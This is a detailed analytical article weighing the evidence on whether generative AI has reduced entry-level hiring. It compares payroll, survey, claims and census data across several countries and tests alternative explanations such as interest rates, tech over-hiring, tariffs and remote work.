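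The economists describe the drop in hiring as about 80%, which is easy to misread because they divide the 4.0 missing hires by 5.06. That appears to be the average number of junior hires per quarter across all firms in the study, and adopters are more than four times the average size. If adopters hire juniors in proportion to their size, a typical adopter used to hire about 22 a quarter, and four fewer would be a drop of 18%. An 80% drop would also be hard to reconcile with a 9% fall in junior employment.

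The difference in size is a more serious problem because this part of the study compares numbers of people, not percentages. If a general slump cut hiring by 20% everywhere, a firm that used to hire 22 juniors a quarter would hire 4.4 fewer, and a firm that used to hire four would hire 0.8 fewer. The comparison would show a gap of 3.6 hires, close to the published 4.0, even if AI had no effect. The figure for separations has the same weakness. The 9% fall in junior employment is less affected because it comes from comparing percentages, but it doesn't show whether fewer hires or more separations caused it.

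The study has other evidence linking the decline to adoption. Adopters looked like other firms for the eight quarters before their first integrator advertisement. Their junior employment began to fall about two quarters after it and was down 8% after eight quarters. A general slump is less likely to explain this pattern, because it would have hit early and late adopters at the same time.

(The date of an advertisement is a rough guide to when a firm began using AI. Some firms will also have adopted it without advertising for anyone, which puts them in the wrong group and probably makes the estimates too small.)

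The decline also started in the first quarter of 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old and could not have taken over much junior work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do, but say they can't test this with their data. Their suggestion fits the argument that firms gain by waiting when they are unsure about AI, and it would explain why firms slowed hiring without dismissing anyone.

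### Government records

Lee Tucker's *You’re (not) Hired* uses administrative records that link workers to their employers, so it doesn't depend on who has a LinkedIn profile or which firms use ADP. Tucker ranked industries within each state by their exposure to AI and followed workers aged 22 to 24. In the most exposed fifth of industries, employment in this age group fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring fell. Employment in less exposed industries stayed stable.

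By early 2025 the hiring rate in the exposed industries had largely recovered, but the problem remained because the same rate means fewer hires when the workforce is smaller. Suppose an industry has 1,000 young workers and hires 100 more each quarter, a rate of 10%. If the group shrinks by 12% to 880 and the industry hires 88 a quarter, the rate is 10% again, but 12 fewer young people are hired each quarter and the group stays at its smaller size.

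Tucker's records classify people by industry, so a receptionist and a programmer at the same software company count as equally exposed to AI. Tucker also finds some evidence that hiring and separations had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic. But when ChatGPT came out, hires to replace leavers fell abruptly among young workers relative to older workers in the same industries. This makes a slow drift since the pandemic a less likely explanation, though the drop again came before most employers were using AI.

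### Young people who never get in

Unlike payroll and résumé data, the government's Current Population Survey includes people without jobs, and it interviews the same households several times. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used it to examine whether employment among young workers was falling because fewer were being hired or because more were leaving their jobs.

In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco divided occupations into three groups by AI exposure. Among people aged 20 to 24, the most exposed occupations' share of employment fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. They then checked each way the share could have fallen.

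The change was among young people entering the labor force, such as students. The rate at which they went straight into a job highly exposed to AI had dropped by more than 3 percentage points since a recent peak in November 2023, while the rate for jobs with low exposure had held steady. Layoffs weren't the reason, because young workers in exposed jobs had not become more likely to move from work into unemployment. Unemployed people in that group were also finding work about as often as everyone else.

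This is close to a direct observation of what Keum described, but the effect is small. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that if all the missing young workers had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage point. They add that the real cause could be something else connected with exposure, such as education.

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, analyzed the same survey with a measure of exposure based partly on how people use Claude. They tracked how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. The rate of starts in jobs with no exposure stayed at about 2% a month, while the rate in the most exposed jobs fell by about half a percentage point. The two rates diverged in 2024. On average since ChatGPT's release, the rate of entry into exposed jobs was 14% lower than in 2022. Workers over 25 showed no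 such drop.

(Anthropic first published the chart with its two lines labeled the wrong way round. It corrected them on March 8, TechInformed reported, so early copies appear to show the opposite result.)

The 14% is only barely statistically significant. Massenkoff and McCrory also point out that young people who didn't start an exposed job may have stayed in the job they had, taken a different one or gone back to school. The first possibility matters most here, because a new job start can be a move between employers. If young accountants have become less willing to switch firms, starts fall even though nobody has been kept from getting a job. The Dallas study is stronger on this point, because it looks separately at people who had been outside the labor force.

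The two studies draw on the same survey, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations. The survey has small samples, and it follows addresses rather than individuals, so it loses graduates who move to another city for a first job. Still, the 2024 timing fits an AI explanation better than a drop in early 2023 would. In July McCrory wrote that hiring of young workers in highly exposed roles had softened over the past year, according to Fortune (2026).

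### Evidence from layoffs

If AI were causing many layoffs, more people from AI-exposed occupations should be claiming unemployment benefits. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, using the previous occupations that applicants list on their claim forms. They found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. Those occupations' share of claims rose from 27.8% in 2017 to 2019 to 30.3% in 2023 to 2025, but the increase was not statistically significant.

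The absence of a surge is informative because the method can detect layoffs. Claims from highly exposed workers jumped after the large layoff announcements most plausibly linked to AI.

But some groups are doing worse than the state as a whole. Claims rose among college graduates in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release and were still elevated in May 2026. They also rose sharply among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and were high in information and professional services. Hyman and colleagues don't attribute this to AI alone, since technology companies were also correcting for their pandemic hiring, but they think that explanation becomes less convincing as claims stay high into 2026.

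None of this points to beginners in particular, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the figures showed no outsized jump for any age group. Unemployment claims probably understate layoffs of beginners, however, because applicants must have earned enough to qualify, and someone dismissed a few weeks into a first job may not have. Many people who lose a job also find another without claiming.

Departures may matter more for older workers. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* raises the possibility that AI is pushing some of them out early, through layoffs or because they would rather retire than learn a new technology. If firms don't replace them, total employment falls through both departures and weak hiring, and it makes little sense to attribute the decline to only one.

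### Britain and France

Evidence from outside the United States helps because other countries experienced the pandemic differently and had different interest rates and employment laws. According to SIEPR, a December 2025 study of Britain by Bouke Klein Teeselink found negative effects on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI, much like those in American research. But the effects begin in 2022, which SIEPR finds surprising because AI was still so limited then.

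The French evidence is more tentative. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, wrote in June that young people's entry into work seemed to be slowing, but that it was too early to determine AI's total effect on employment. It also noted a first wave of layoffs attributed to AI in finance and computing, though it said AI was sometimes a pretext. Genre and Parpais, writing for the Banque de France, describe a survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees were using generative AI, and firms expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. That effect could come from fewer hires or more departures, so the forecast doesn't help decide between them.

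### Why job postings are a poor substitute for hires

Many studies use job postings in place of hires because postings are available almost immediately and in enormous numbers. But the number of postings can easily differ from the number of hires, because one advertisement may fill twenty positions or none, and a firm that recruits on campus or keeps its interns may never advertise its junior jobs.

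AI has made job postings a less reliable measure of hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which AI led employers to post more jobs that they had less intention of filling. If a manager can produce an advertisement in a minute, postings may rise while hires fall. Postings can also overstate a decline in hiring when job titles change. Anthropic's economists note that fewer postings for a role exposed to AI may be offset by more openings in a related one.

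Studies of job postings disagree. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that total postings at firms adopting AI fell relative to those at other firms from early 2023. They take this as a sign that the adopters wanted fewer workers and weren't just short of applicants. A Federal Reserve analysis that SIEPR cites found no negative effect of AI adoption on firms' postings. SIEPR also reports that postings for software developers, who are among the workers most exposed to AI, grew faster than those for other jobs over the year to mid-2026.

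None of these results is conclusive about beginners. Hosseini and Lichtinger's posting counts don't record seniority and begin only in late 2021. A boom in developer postings could be mostly openings for experienced people, which would be consistent with everything Keum said.

The text of job postings has been more useful than their number. Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to identify the tasks in each posting. At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in junior postings after 2023, while senior postings showed no similar change. The researchers found no sign of tasks moving from senior jobs to junior ones, which IBM says it has arranged for its new recruits.

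### What employers report

Employers' own accounts are much more positive. *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era* reports a spring 2026 survey by the Strada Institute for the Future of Work. The survey covered 1,498 executives and senior talent leaders, according to the Learn & Work Ecosystem Library's *Research* (2026). Among employers that had at least explored using AI, 46% reported an increase in entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% reported a decrease, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). For 2026, 46% expected AI to increase entry-level hiring and 17% expected a decrease.

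The survey measures something different from the hiring studies it appears to contradict. A presenter explains in Strada's *Employer Alignment* that it was open only to organizations that hire at the entry level, so an employer that had stopped hiring beginners was probably missing from it. The survey also counts employers rather than jobs, so a restaurant group that hires two extra people offsets a bank that cancels 500 graduate jobs. It covers all kinds of entry-level work, including the jobs less exposed to AI, where ADP's records also show employment of young workers growing.

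The question is also hard to answer because few executives can know how many beginners they would have hired without AI. Executives at a growing company that uses AI will tend to credit AI with some of the growth.

Among employers who expected something to reduce entry-level hiring in 2026, 33% named market or economic conditions as the most important factor, and 16% named greater use of AI. More than 40% of employers said AI had increased the analytical work they gave to beginners. This conflicts with the evidence from job postings, though managers can give new recruits harder work without changing the advertisement.

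Chief executives were much gloomier in another survey, by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman's research forum and the New York Stock Exchange. Nearly 43% of the 415 surveyed expected to reduce their focus on entry-level hiring over the next two years, up from 17% a year earlier, according to VCPost's *More Companies Looking To Slash Junior Roles* (2026). The one-year change is striking, but these are expectations, and a reduced "focus" doesn't show how many fewer people they would hire.

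A survey that the research firm Gartner (2026) published in July asked about something that had already happened. Of 110 heads of human resources, 22% said that at least one business leader in their organization had stopped hiring for entry-level roles because of AI automation. That's a low bar for a large company, where one department head out of fifty would be enough. (Gartner also collected the answers in late 2025, so they are older than Strada's.)

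Other employers have blamed the economy. The *College Hiring Outlook* (2026), an annual survey by Drexel University's LeBow College of Business, found employers' optimism at its lowest in more than a decade and described a job market shaped by prolonged economic uncertainty.

The survey results differ too much to outweigh hiring records. Brookings adds that executives are under pressure to show they are using AI, which gives them a reason to attribute too many of their hiring and layoff decisions to it. That may have inflated both Strada's 46% and Gartner's 22%.

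### How strong the evidence is, and whether it holds outside tech

There is fairly strong evidence that weak hiring, not a rise in departures, has held back young workers in AI-exposed jobs. Payrolls, résumés, administrative records and a household survey have different flaws, but none shows young people leaving these jobs in greater numbers. The size of the drop in hiring is far less certain. AI's share of it is too, because a general hiring slump would also mainly affect people trying to enter these jobs.

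The pattern extends well beyond technology companies. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that high-tech industries employ only 9.9% of college-educated workers, and it names low hiring as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. Tucker found fewer early-career hires in more exposed industries across most sectors. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that the drop in junior hiring at firms that adopted AI was spread across industries. In the Dallas study, the most common jobs in the highly exposed group were retail supervisor, secretary and customer service representative, and few people in those jobs work in tech.

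The technology industry stands out for its layoffs. California's claims data show elevated job losses among exposed workers in the Bay Area and in tech-related sectors, but no comparable rise statewide. The experts' view that AI weakens entry-level hiring more than it causes layoffs therefore fits insurers, banks and retailers better than it fits companies like Meta, which both cancelled open roles and laid people off in 2026.

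## Other explanations for weak junior hiring

Besides the tariffs, geopolitical tension and economic uncertainty that CBS News mentioned, economists have blamed weak junior hiring on higher interest rates, remote work, a growing supply of graduates and a correction after technology companies overhired during the pandemic. Any of these could make it harder for beginners to find work, but at different times and in different jobs than AI would.

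| Explanation | When junior hiring should weaken | Where it should weaken most |
|---|---|---|
| AI does junior work | As employers adopt it, so mostly from 2024 | Desk jobs that AI can do |
| Workers stay put, leaving fewer openings | Whenever quits fall | Every kind of job |
| Higher interest rates | From spring 2022, easing after rates fall | Firms that borrow, or that hire for future growth |
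| Correction after over-hiring | From 2022, for a few years | Technology companies |
| Tariffs and war | From 2025 | Manufacturing and trade |
| More graduates | Gradually, over a decade or more | Graduate jobs, with falling pay |
| Remote work | From 2020 | Jobs people can do from home |

### Few hires and few layoffs

In September 2025 Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, described a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market in which young people were struggling to find jobs (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Goldman economists on the Gen Z hiring nightmare*). Low hiring and low firing go together because many hires replace people who have left. Suppose a firm of 1,000 people usually loses 120 a year to resignations and retirements but now loses only 90. If it replaces all of them, it stays the same size but hires 25% fewer people, even if AI has no effect on its hiring.

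Many beginners are struggling even in jobs that AI hardly touches, which suggests that AI isn't the only cause of weak junior hiring. Seasonal hiring of teenagers slowed in 2025 in the sectors least affected by AI, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026). EPI points out that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people without degrees as well as among young graduates, and concludes that AI probably isn't driving the weakness.

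Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased job separations since ChatGPT's release, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The agency used labor force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and sorted jobs by their exposure to AI and by whether AI was more likely to assist workers or replace them.

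| Hiring rate in Canada | Six months before November 2022 | Six months before August 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 15 to 29, jobs with little AI exposure | 4.0% | 3.3% | −18% |
| Ages 15 to 29, jobs more open to substitution | 3.2% | 3.0% | −6% |
| Coding-intensive jobs | 2.5% | 1.9% | −24% |

Youth hiring fell almost three times as much, in relative terms, in the jobs with little exposure. AI alone would have produced the reverse.

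This is good evidence that something other than AI has hurt young Canadians, but weaker evidence that AI hasn't. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, listed US tariffs, swings in immigration and rapid population growth as competing forces. If such forces cut youth hiring by 18% in warehouses and kitchens, a comparison with offices wouldn't show a 6% cut caused by AI there. The age group also mixes 15-year-olds in shops with 29-year-old accountants, which could hide a decline limited to recent graduates.

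*The Weakest Link*, another Canadian study, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring and the rest to separations. Keum described the same channel, but AI need not be the main cause of the weak hiring. Unemployment among 15- to 19-year-olds had passed 20% by mid-2026, and few people that age compete for the office jobs that AI can do.

A uniform freeze doesn't explain everything, however. Ahn and Carollo's *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026) reports that, since language models arrived, job-finding and job-switching rates have fallen more for American workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for others. The Bank of Canada also found that job-finding had worsened more for highly exposed workers since 2019, while separations stayed about equal. (Statistics Canada measures from late 2022, so both could be right if much of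 the relative decline came before ChatGPT.) The Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports a similar pattern in permanent hiring of young people.

The fall in job-switching makes the American result harder to interpret. When workers exposed to AI stay in their jobs, they leave fewer vacancies, so some of the weak hiring in their occupations may come from their caution about moving.

An aging population's demand for care can also widen the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI, even without any effect from AI, because home health aides are among the least exposed workers. Lichtenberg reported that in late 2025 nearly every US sector outside health care had weak, zero or negative job growth. But demand for care can't explain the large gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found within professional, information and financial services.

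The latest national figures still show very little hiring. AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and that unemployment fell to 4.0%. Jobs and unemployment can fall together if the number of people who want work is shrinking or barely growing. Goldman's David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei predicted in 2025 that aging and lower immigration would hold back the supply of workers. The two figures also come from separate surveys, and their results often differ in any one month.

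November's payrolls say little about AI. They missed the forecast by 96,000 jobs, six times Goldman's estimate of what AI subtracts in a month.

### Interest rates and the dispute over timing

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Looking for the Ladder*, a paper for the Washington think tank the Economic Innovation Group, Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet call young workers' troubles "the predictable consequences of a classic macroeconomic shock", meaning the steepest rise in interest rates in four decades.

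Higher interest rates can hurt beginners more than experienced workers because a beginner is partly an investment, and higher rates make investments that pay off slowly less attractive. In an invented example, a firm loses $30,000 on a beginner at the start, then gains $11,000 a year for three years. If the firm discounts future money at 1% a year, those gains are worth about $32,400 today, so the hire is profitable, but at 6% they are worth only about $29,400, so it isn't. An experienced recruit who earns the firm money from the first month is a safer investment at either rate. So the fact that young workers have suffered while older ones haven't isn't enough to show whether AI or interest rates are responsible.

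Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job postings declined more in AI-exposed occupations than in others, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Brookings cites a second study with similar results. Language models can't have caused the start of the decline, because employers didn't have them yet. They probably didn't cause much of the decline in the following year either, since only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, according to the think tank Employ America.

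The simplest of three replies to this argument is that job postings aren't hires. Tucker's hiring records in *You're (not) Hired* show the sharp drop just after ChatGPT's release. But an immediate effect is hard to explain when so few firms were using AI.

Another reply is that the decline may have had different causes at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, with their fullest controls, the decline became significant only in 2024. SIEPR considers it plausible that other factors drove the fall around 2022 and that AI had a direct effect by 2024, when more firms were using better models. This is the most convincing answer to the critics, but accepting it means no longer attributing the losses of 2022 and 2023 to AI.

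The third reply is that higher interest rates explain the later years of the decline poorly, though they explain its start better. The Federal Reserve started cutting rates in September 2024 and cut them again in late 2025, yet the gap in the payroll data widened between July 2025 and June 2026. Rates remained far above their 2021 level, and hiring responds to them with a delay, so the timing isn't decisive. But the payroll gap also remained after controlling for interest-rate sensitivity.

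### Over-hiring in technology

Technology companies hired very fast in 2020 and 2021, and a company with too many staff doesn't need to hire more. In Canada, the hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs rose above 5% around then, Mehdi told CityNews. It had fallen to 2.5% by the months before ChatGPT's release and reached 1.9% by August 2026, so at least four-fifths of the drop from the peak came before ChatGPT. Mehdi said people often mistake this kind of adjustment for an effect of AI.

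Over-hiring can also explain why beginners suffer most. People hired in 2021 at age 23 are now 28. If their employer keeps them and stops recruiting, its employment falls only among people in their early twenties.

But a company can work through a surplus of staff in a few years by not replacing everyone who leaves. For example, a company might have 1,200 employees, need only 1,000, and lose 12% of its staff each year. If it replaces half of those who leave, it shrinks by 6% a year and reaches the right size in about three years. A correction that began in mid-2022 should have been mostly over by mid-2025, although it would take longer if fewer people were quitting. Over-hiring in tech also can't explain much of what happened at insurers and banks, and excluding technology firms barely narrowed the gap in the payroll study.

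The experience of recent computer science graduates fits both explanations. Their unemployment rate is now among the highest of any graduates, close to the rates in anthropology and art history, according to FAI's *The Bottom Rung*. The Economist analyzed ten years of surveys of new graduates and found that between 2022 and 2024 the full-time employment rate fell by only 1.5 percentage points among those who had studied the fields least exposed to AI, such as education, philosophy and civil engineering. Graduates in more exposed fields, such as computer science, did markedly worse. One would expect this if AI, which is good at programming, were replacing junior programmers, but also if the companies that hire programmers had spent those two years recovering from 2021.

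### Tariffs and war

The Trump administration imposed its sweeping tariffs in 2025, and the war with Iran began in February 2026. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI had already fallen behind by 2024, so neither event can have started the decline, though both could have prolonged it.

Tariffs should mostly hurt jobs with little exposure to AI, such as factory work, so they are unlikely to explain weaker hiring in more exposed jobs. In Canada, which depends heavily on trade with the United States, payroll employment in auto-parts manufacturing dropped sharply in 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. When tariffs eliminate factory jobs, they reduce employment in the less exposed group. This narrows the gap between the two groups and could hide some of AI's effect.

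Uncertainty can reduce hiring even at firms that tariffs don't directly affect. A bank that imports nothing may still put off hiring graduates if it fears a recession. Statistics Canada (2026) reported that uncertainty weighed on hiring intentions in 2025 and that young people were affected most, with unemployment among 15- to 24-year-olds reaching 14.6% that September. Hiring data look much the same whether a firm is waiting to see what happens to trade or what AI can do.

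Investment can help tell these explanations apart, because a company that is nervous about the economy should hesitate to buy equipment as well as to hire. That happened in Canada, where business investment at the end of 2025 was 1.6% below its level before the trade disruptions. Meta, by contrast, cancelled 6,000 open roles while planning to spend far more on data centers and other capital, so general uncertainty is a poor explanation for those cancellations.

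### More graduates for the same jobs

Recent graduates' advantage in employment rates began shrinking in the 2010s, long before generative AI, according to Employ America. Their unemployment rate was already higher than that of the rest of the working-age population shortly before the pandemic, and again from early 2021. One possible reason is that more people have degrees. Tucker lists rising education among workers in AI-exposed occupations as a potential explanation for the changes in early-career hiring that began around the pandemic.

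A glut of graduates would lower their pay and leave some without work, but it would give employers no reason to employ fewer of them in total. A fall in demand for beginners would reduce both pay and employment. In ADP's records, young workers' employment in the occupations more exposed to AI fell by 11%. A glut can't explain that unless employers were filling those jobs with older people instead.

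Some of the graduates' apparent decline comes from how governments measure unemployment. EIG's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* points out that the unemployment rate covers only people who are working or looking for work. If, among 100 young people without degrees, 75 have jobs, 10 are looking and 15 are doing neither, their unemployment rate is 10 out of 85, or about 12%. If five of the ten then give up looking, the rate drops to 5 out of 80, or about 6%, and graduates look worse by comparison even though nobody has found a job.

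InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* compares 22- to 27-year-olds with and without degrees. It finds that the shrinking advantage has more to do with a long-term shift in labor force participation among those without degrees than with struggling graduates, and that the timing doesn't fit AI as the cause.

### Graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026

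Fairlie and Wu (2026) report in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that the class of 2026 did not face the highest unemployment among new graduates in years. Larry Fink, the chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that it might.

The study uses individual records from the Current Population Survey through August 2026. It covers people aged 22 to 25 who are no longer in school and whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree. Fairlie and Wu focus on June, July and August because new graduates enter the job market then, and their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year. They compare summer 2026 with the four previous summers, since economists don't agree on when AI began to matter. Comparing a summer with the preceding spring would show a jump in unemployment every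 year.

The rate in summer 2026 was 7.3%, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). It was 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024.

Fairlie and Wu also compared recent graduates with graduates aged 30 to 49, who aren't beginners, and with people in their early twenties without degrees, who do less of the work that AI can do. If AI were shutting out educated beginners, recent graduates' unemployment should have risen relative to both groups. It didn't rise significantly relative to either. Falling participation among young people without degrees would, if anything, have made graduates look worse by comparison, which makes the lack of a significant difference more convincing.

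Official unemployment also leaves out people who want a job but haven't looked for one in the past four weeks. Fairlie and Wu call them the "sidelined unemployed". Including them adds nearly two percentage points to recent graduates' unemployment rate, but the wider measure didn't rise significantly in summer 2026 either.

This is the best evidence against a crisis for graduates as a whole. But only one of the comparison summers, 2022, came before ChatGPT, and the 2026 rate was a full point higher than in 2022. If AI had been gradually raising unemployment since 2023, the later comparison summers would include some of its effect and make 2026 look normal. The comparison groups partly guard against this, but a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a modest effect.

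(The 7.3% isn't a sudden rise from the 5.6% that the New York Fed reported for early 2026. That figure covers people aged 22 to 27 and comes from a quieter time of year. It was, however, 1.6 points higher than three years earlier, SIEPR notes.)

Fairlie and Wu's finding seems to contradict the payroll study, but both can be right. Here is an invented group of 1,000 graduates who are working or looking for work:

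| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Working in AI-exposed occupations | 400 | 350 |
| Working in less exposed occupations | 530 | 580 |
| Unemployed | 70 | 70 |

Fifty graduates who would have become analysts or programmers have taken other jobs. Employment in exposed occupations is 20% lower than if it had kept pace with other occupations, which is about the size of the gap in the payroll study. Yet unemployment is 7% in both columns. The 50 may earn less and make little use of what they studied, but they would not show up in either of Fairlie and Wu's measures.

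There are jobs for young graduates to move into. EPI finds that 85% of them work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years. Others may have gone back to university, which takes them out of the study.

Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do remotely. This fits research that Dobson (2026) describes in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, in which working from home weakens employers' incentive to hire young people. Remote work spread in 2020, early enough to explain a decline that began before ChatGPT.

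The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because AI can do much of the work that people can do from home. Payroll records and online profiles support opposite conclusions about which matters more. Comparing employers that have called everyone back to the office with those whose staff remain at home could help settle the question. If remote work is the problem, only the employers back in the office should be hiring beginners again. If AI is the problem, returning to the office should make little difference.

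## How long weaker hiring could last

Ken Matos, the most optimistic of the people CBS News quoted, hoped that the money companies had moved into technology would go "back into labor dollars once the technology is set up." If he is right, later graduates should do better than this year's. Goldman Sachs instead expects one more year of low hiring and few layoffs before AI starts to displace more people.

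### Whether the money comes back

Matos's forecast assumes that companies pay for AI once, and that the finished systems need people to work with them.

The first assumption is doubtful, because companies keep paying for AI after they install it. In an invented example, a firm takes $1 million from its hiring budget to set up a system. If the system then costs $100,000 a year to run, $900,000 can go back to hiring, but if it costs $800,000, only $200,000 can. Companies also haven't slowed their buying yet. Lichtenberg reported that companies worldwide will put more than $1 trillion into AI-related capital spending in 2026. Matos's forecast fits an insurer installing a claims system better than it fits Meta, whose data center spending has no obvious end date.

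There is some support for the second assumption. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, the Ramp and Revelio Labs study that found more entry-level staff at heavy AI spenders, report that total employment at those firms also rose by about 10% after adoption. The gains came gradually, as Matos would expect. But firms that spent little on AI saw no significant change, and growing firms can afford more of everything. (Two of the three economists work for Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending.)

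Even if the money returns, it may go to different people. Matos told CBS News that laid-off workers don't necessarily get the next jobs, because the roles are different. Goldman Sachs analyst Evan Tylenda makes a similar point in the firm's *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026). The jobs most in need of workers include cleaning, home health care and skilled technical work, and he estimates that meeting demand for electric power will take about 500,000 more workers by 2030. A graphic designer who loses a job to AI can't easily become a lineworker. A 22-year-old has more time to retrain and less experience to lose, so the mismatch should be a smaller problem for beginners than for the laid-off workers Matos described.

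### How many firms use AI

Greg Daco told CBS News that about 10% of firms were using AI to produce goods and services, and that only some of those were replacing workers with it. The 10% figure matches the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, but the bureau had stopped asking the question that produced that figure six months before the article appeared.

Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker whose marketing staff wrote every advertisement with a chatbot could truthfully answer no. The bureau then began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and measured adoption jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The jump came from firms reporting uses that the old question didn't cover, not from a sudden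 rise in adoption.

| Reading | What the survey asked about | Share of businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Producing goods or services | About 10% |
| Late 2025 | Any business function | 17% |
| Early May 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
| About June 2026 | Any business function | 19.5% |
| December 2026 | Any business function | 25.0% |

The May reading comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and Lichtenberg reported the June one. So the broader question produced a figure about twice Daco's when he spoke, and its figure is now two and a half times his. Adoption in December was 2.3 points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

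(The wording has changed yet again. Since October 19, after an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly known as AI, as Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence*, noticed. This could have affected the December reading. But in Willison's averages of six earlier surveys, adoption was already above 21% in every size of firm, so a good part of the rise came before the change.)

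The share of firms that use AI also understates the share of workers at those firms, because most firms are tiny and large ones use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI last winter and that those firms accounted for 32% of employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used it. Young workers in exposed jobs have fallen furthest behind in those industries, so Daco's 10% greatly understates the share of beginners who apply to employers that use AI.

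Low adoption could mean that AI's effect on jobs is small, or that it is only beginning. The case for a small effect rests on businesses' answers to another Census survey question, about whether AI had changed their total employment in the past six months. Last winter 2.3% said AI had increased employment, 2.0% said AI had decreased it and 95.7% reported no change, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). Two years earlier the figures were almost the same, at 2.8%, 2.6% and 94.6%.

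(These are probably percentages of the firms that use AI. Only about 5% of firms used it in the first round, and 5.4% reported a change. If the percentages covered all firms, practically every user would have had to report one.)

On that reading, a typical firm using AI was no more likely to see its employment change than one two years before, but many more firms were using it. The working paper found that 57% of these firms used AI in three business functions or fewer, and that firms using it in more functions were more likely to report cutting jobs. If firms keep extending AI to more functions, more of them will probably cut jobs.

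Executives expect this too. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment at their firms over the past three years, but the executives as a group expected it to cut employment by an average of 0.7% over the next three. A 0.7% cut to the 165 million jobs in the United States would be about 32,000 jobs a month over three years, twice Goldman's estimate for the year to spring 2026. These forecasts can easily be wrong, and employees in the same study expected AI to add jobs.

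The effect is therefore more likely to be in its early stages than to stay small. But neither survey would detect the change Keum described, because a firm that hires five experienced people instead of five graduates can truthfully report that AI didn't change its total employment.

### What Boston Consulting Group projected

The figure of up to 15% of US jobs comes from an April 2026 report by Boston Consulting Group. The firm gave a range of 10% to 15% in five years "or perhaps further in the future", and wrote that its analysis was not an unemployment forecast.

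BCG sorted American jobs into about 1,500 roles and judged which tasks in each role current AI could do. A task qualified if it was structured, followed rules, used data an AI system could access, and needed neither physical presence nor much emotional skill. A role's automation potential is the share of working time spent on such tasks. BCG excluded roles below the average of 40%, which left 43% of jobs.

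It then assessed whether AI would replace or assist people in each remaining role, and whether customers would buy more if the work became cheaper.

| | Customers would buy more | Demand is limited |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists people | 5% of jobs, such as software engineers | 14%, such as content marketers |
| AI replaces people | 12%, such as insurance sales agents | 12%, such as call center representatives |

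All the eliminated jobs come from the bottom row. Where demand is limited, BCG multiplied the number of jobs by the automation potential. Where customers would buy more, it multiplied the result again, by a factor between 0.5 and 1. For example, 100,000 call center jobs with a potential of 60% would give 60,000 vulnerable jobs, while 100,000 insurance agents with the same potential and a factor of 0.75 would give 45,000. (The potentials and the 0.75 are invented.)

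This estimate treats every hour of work that AI could take over as an hour of employment at risk. To cut jobs, an employer has to install the system and then combine the remaining work into fewer jobs. BCG itself expects any effect on employment to come several years after AI becomes able to automate the work, so five years seems early. The total also leaves out jobs that AI creates.

The estimate is also lower because BCG assumed that AI's abilities would stay at their early 2026 level. BCG wrote that it would have to revisit its framework if AI could reliably do open-ended work that calls for judgment. That change would affect software engineering most. BCG put software engineering in the safest of its four groups because people still design the systems, but said that a leap in AI agents could leave a smaller number of senior engineers producing much more.

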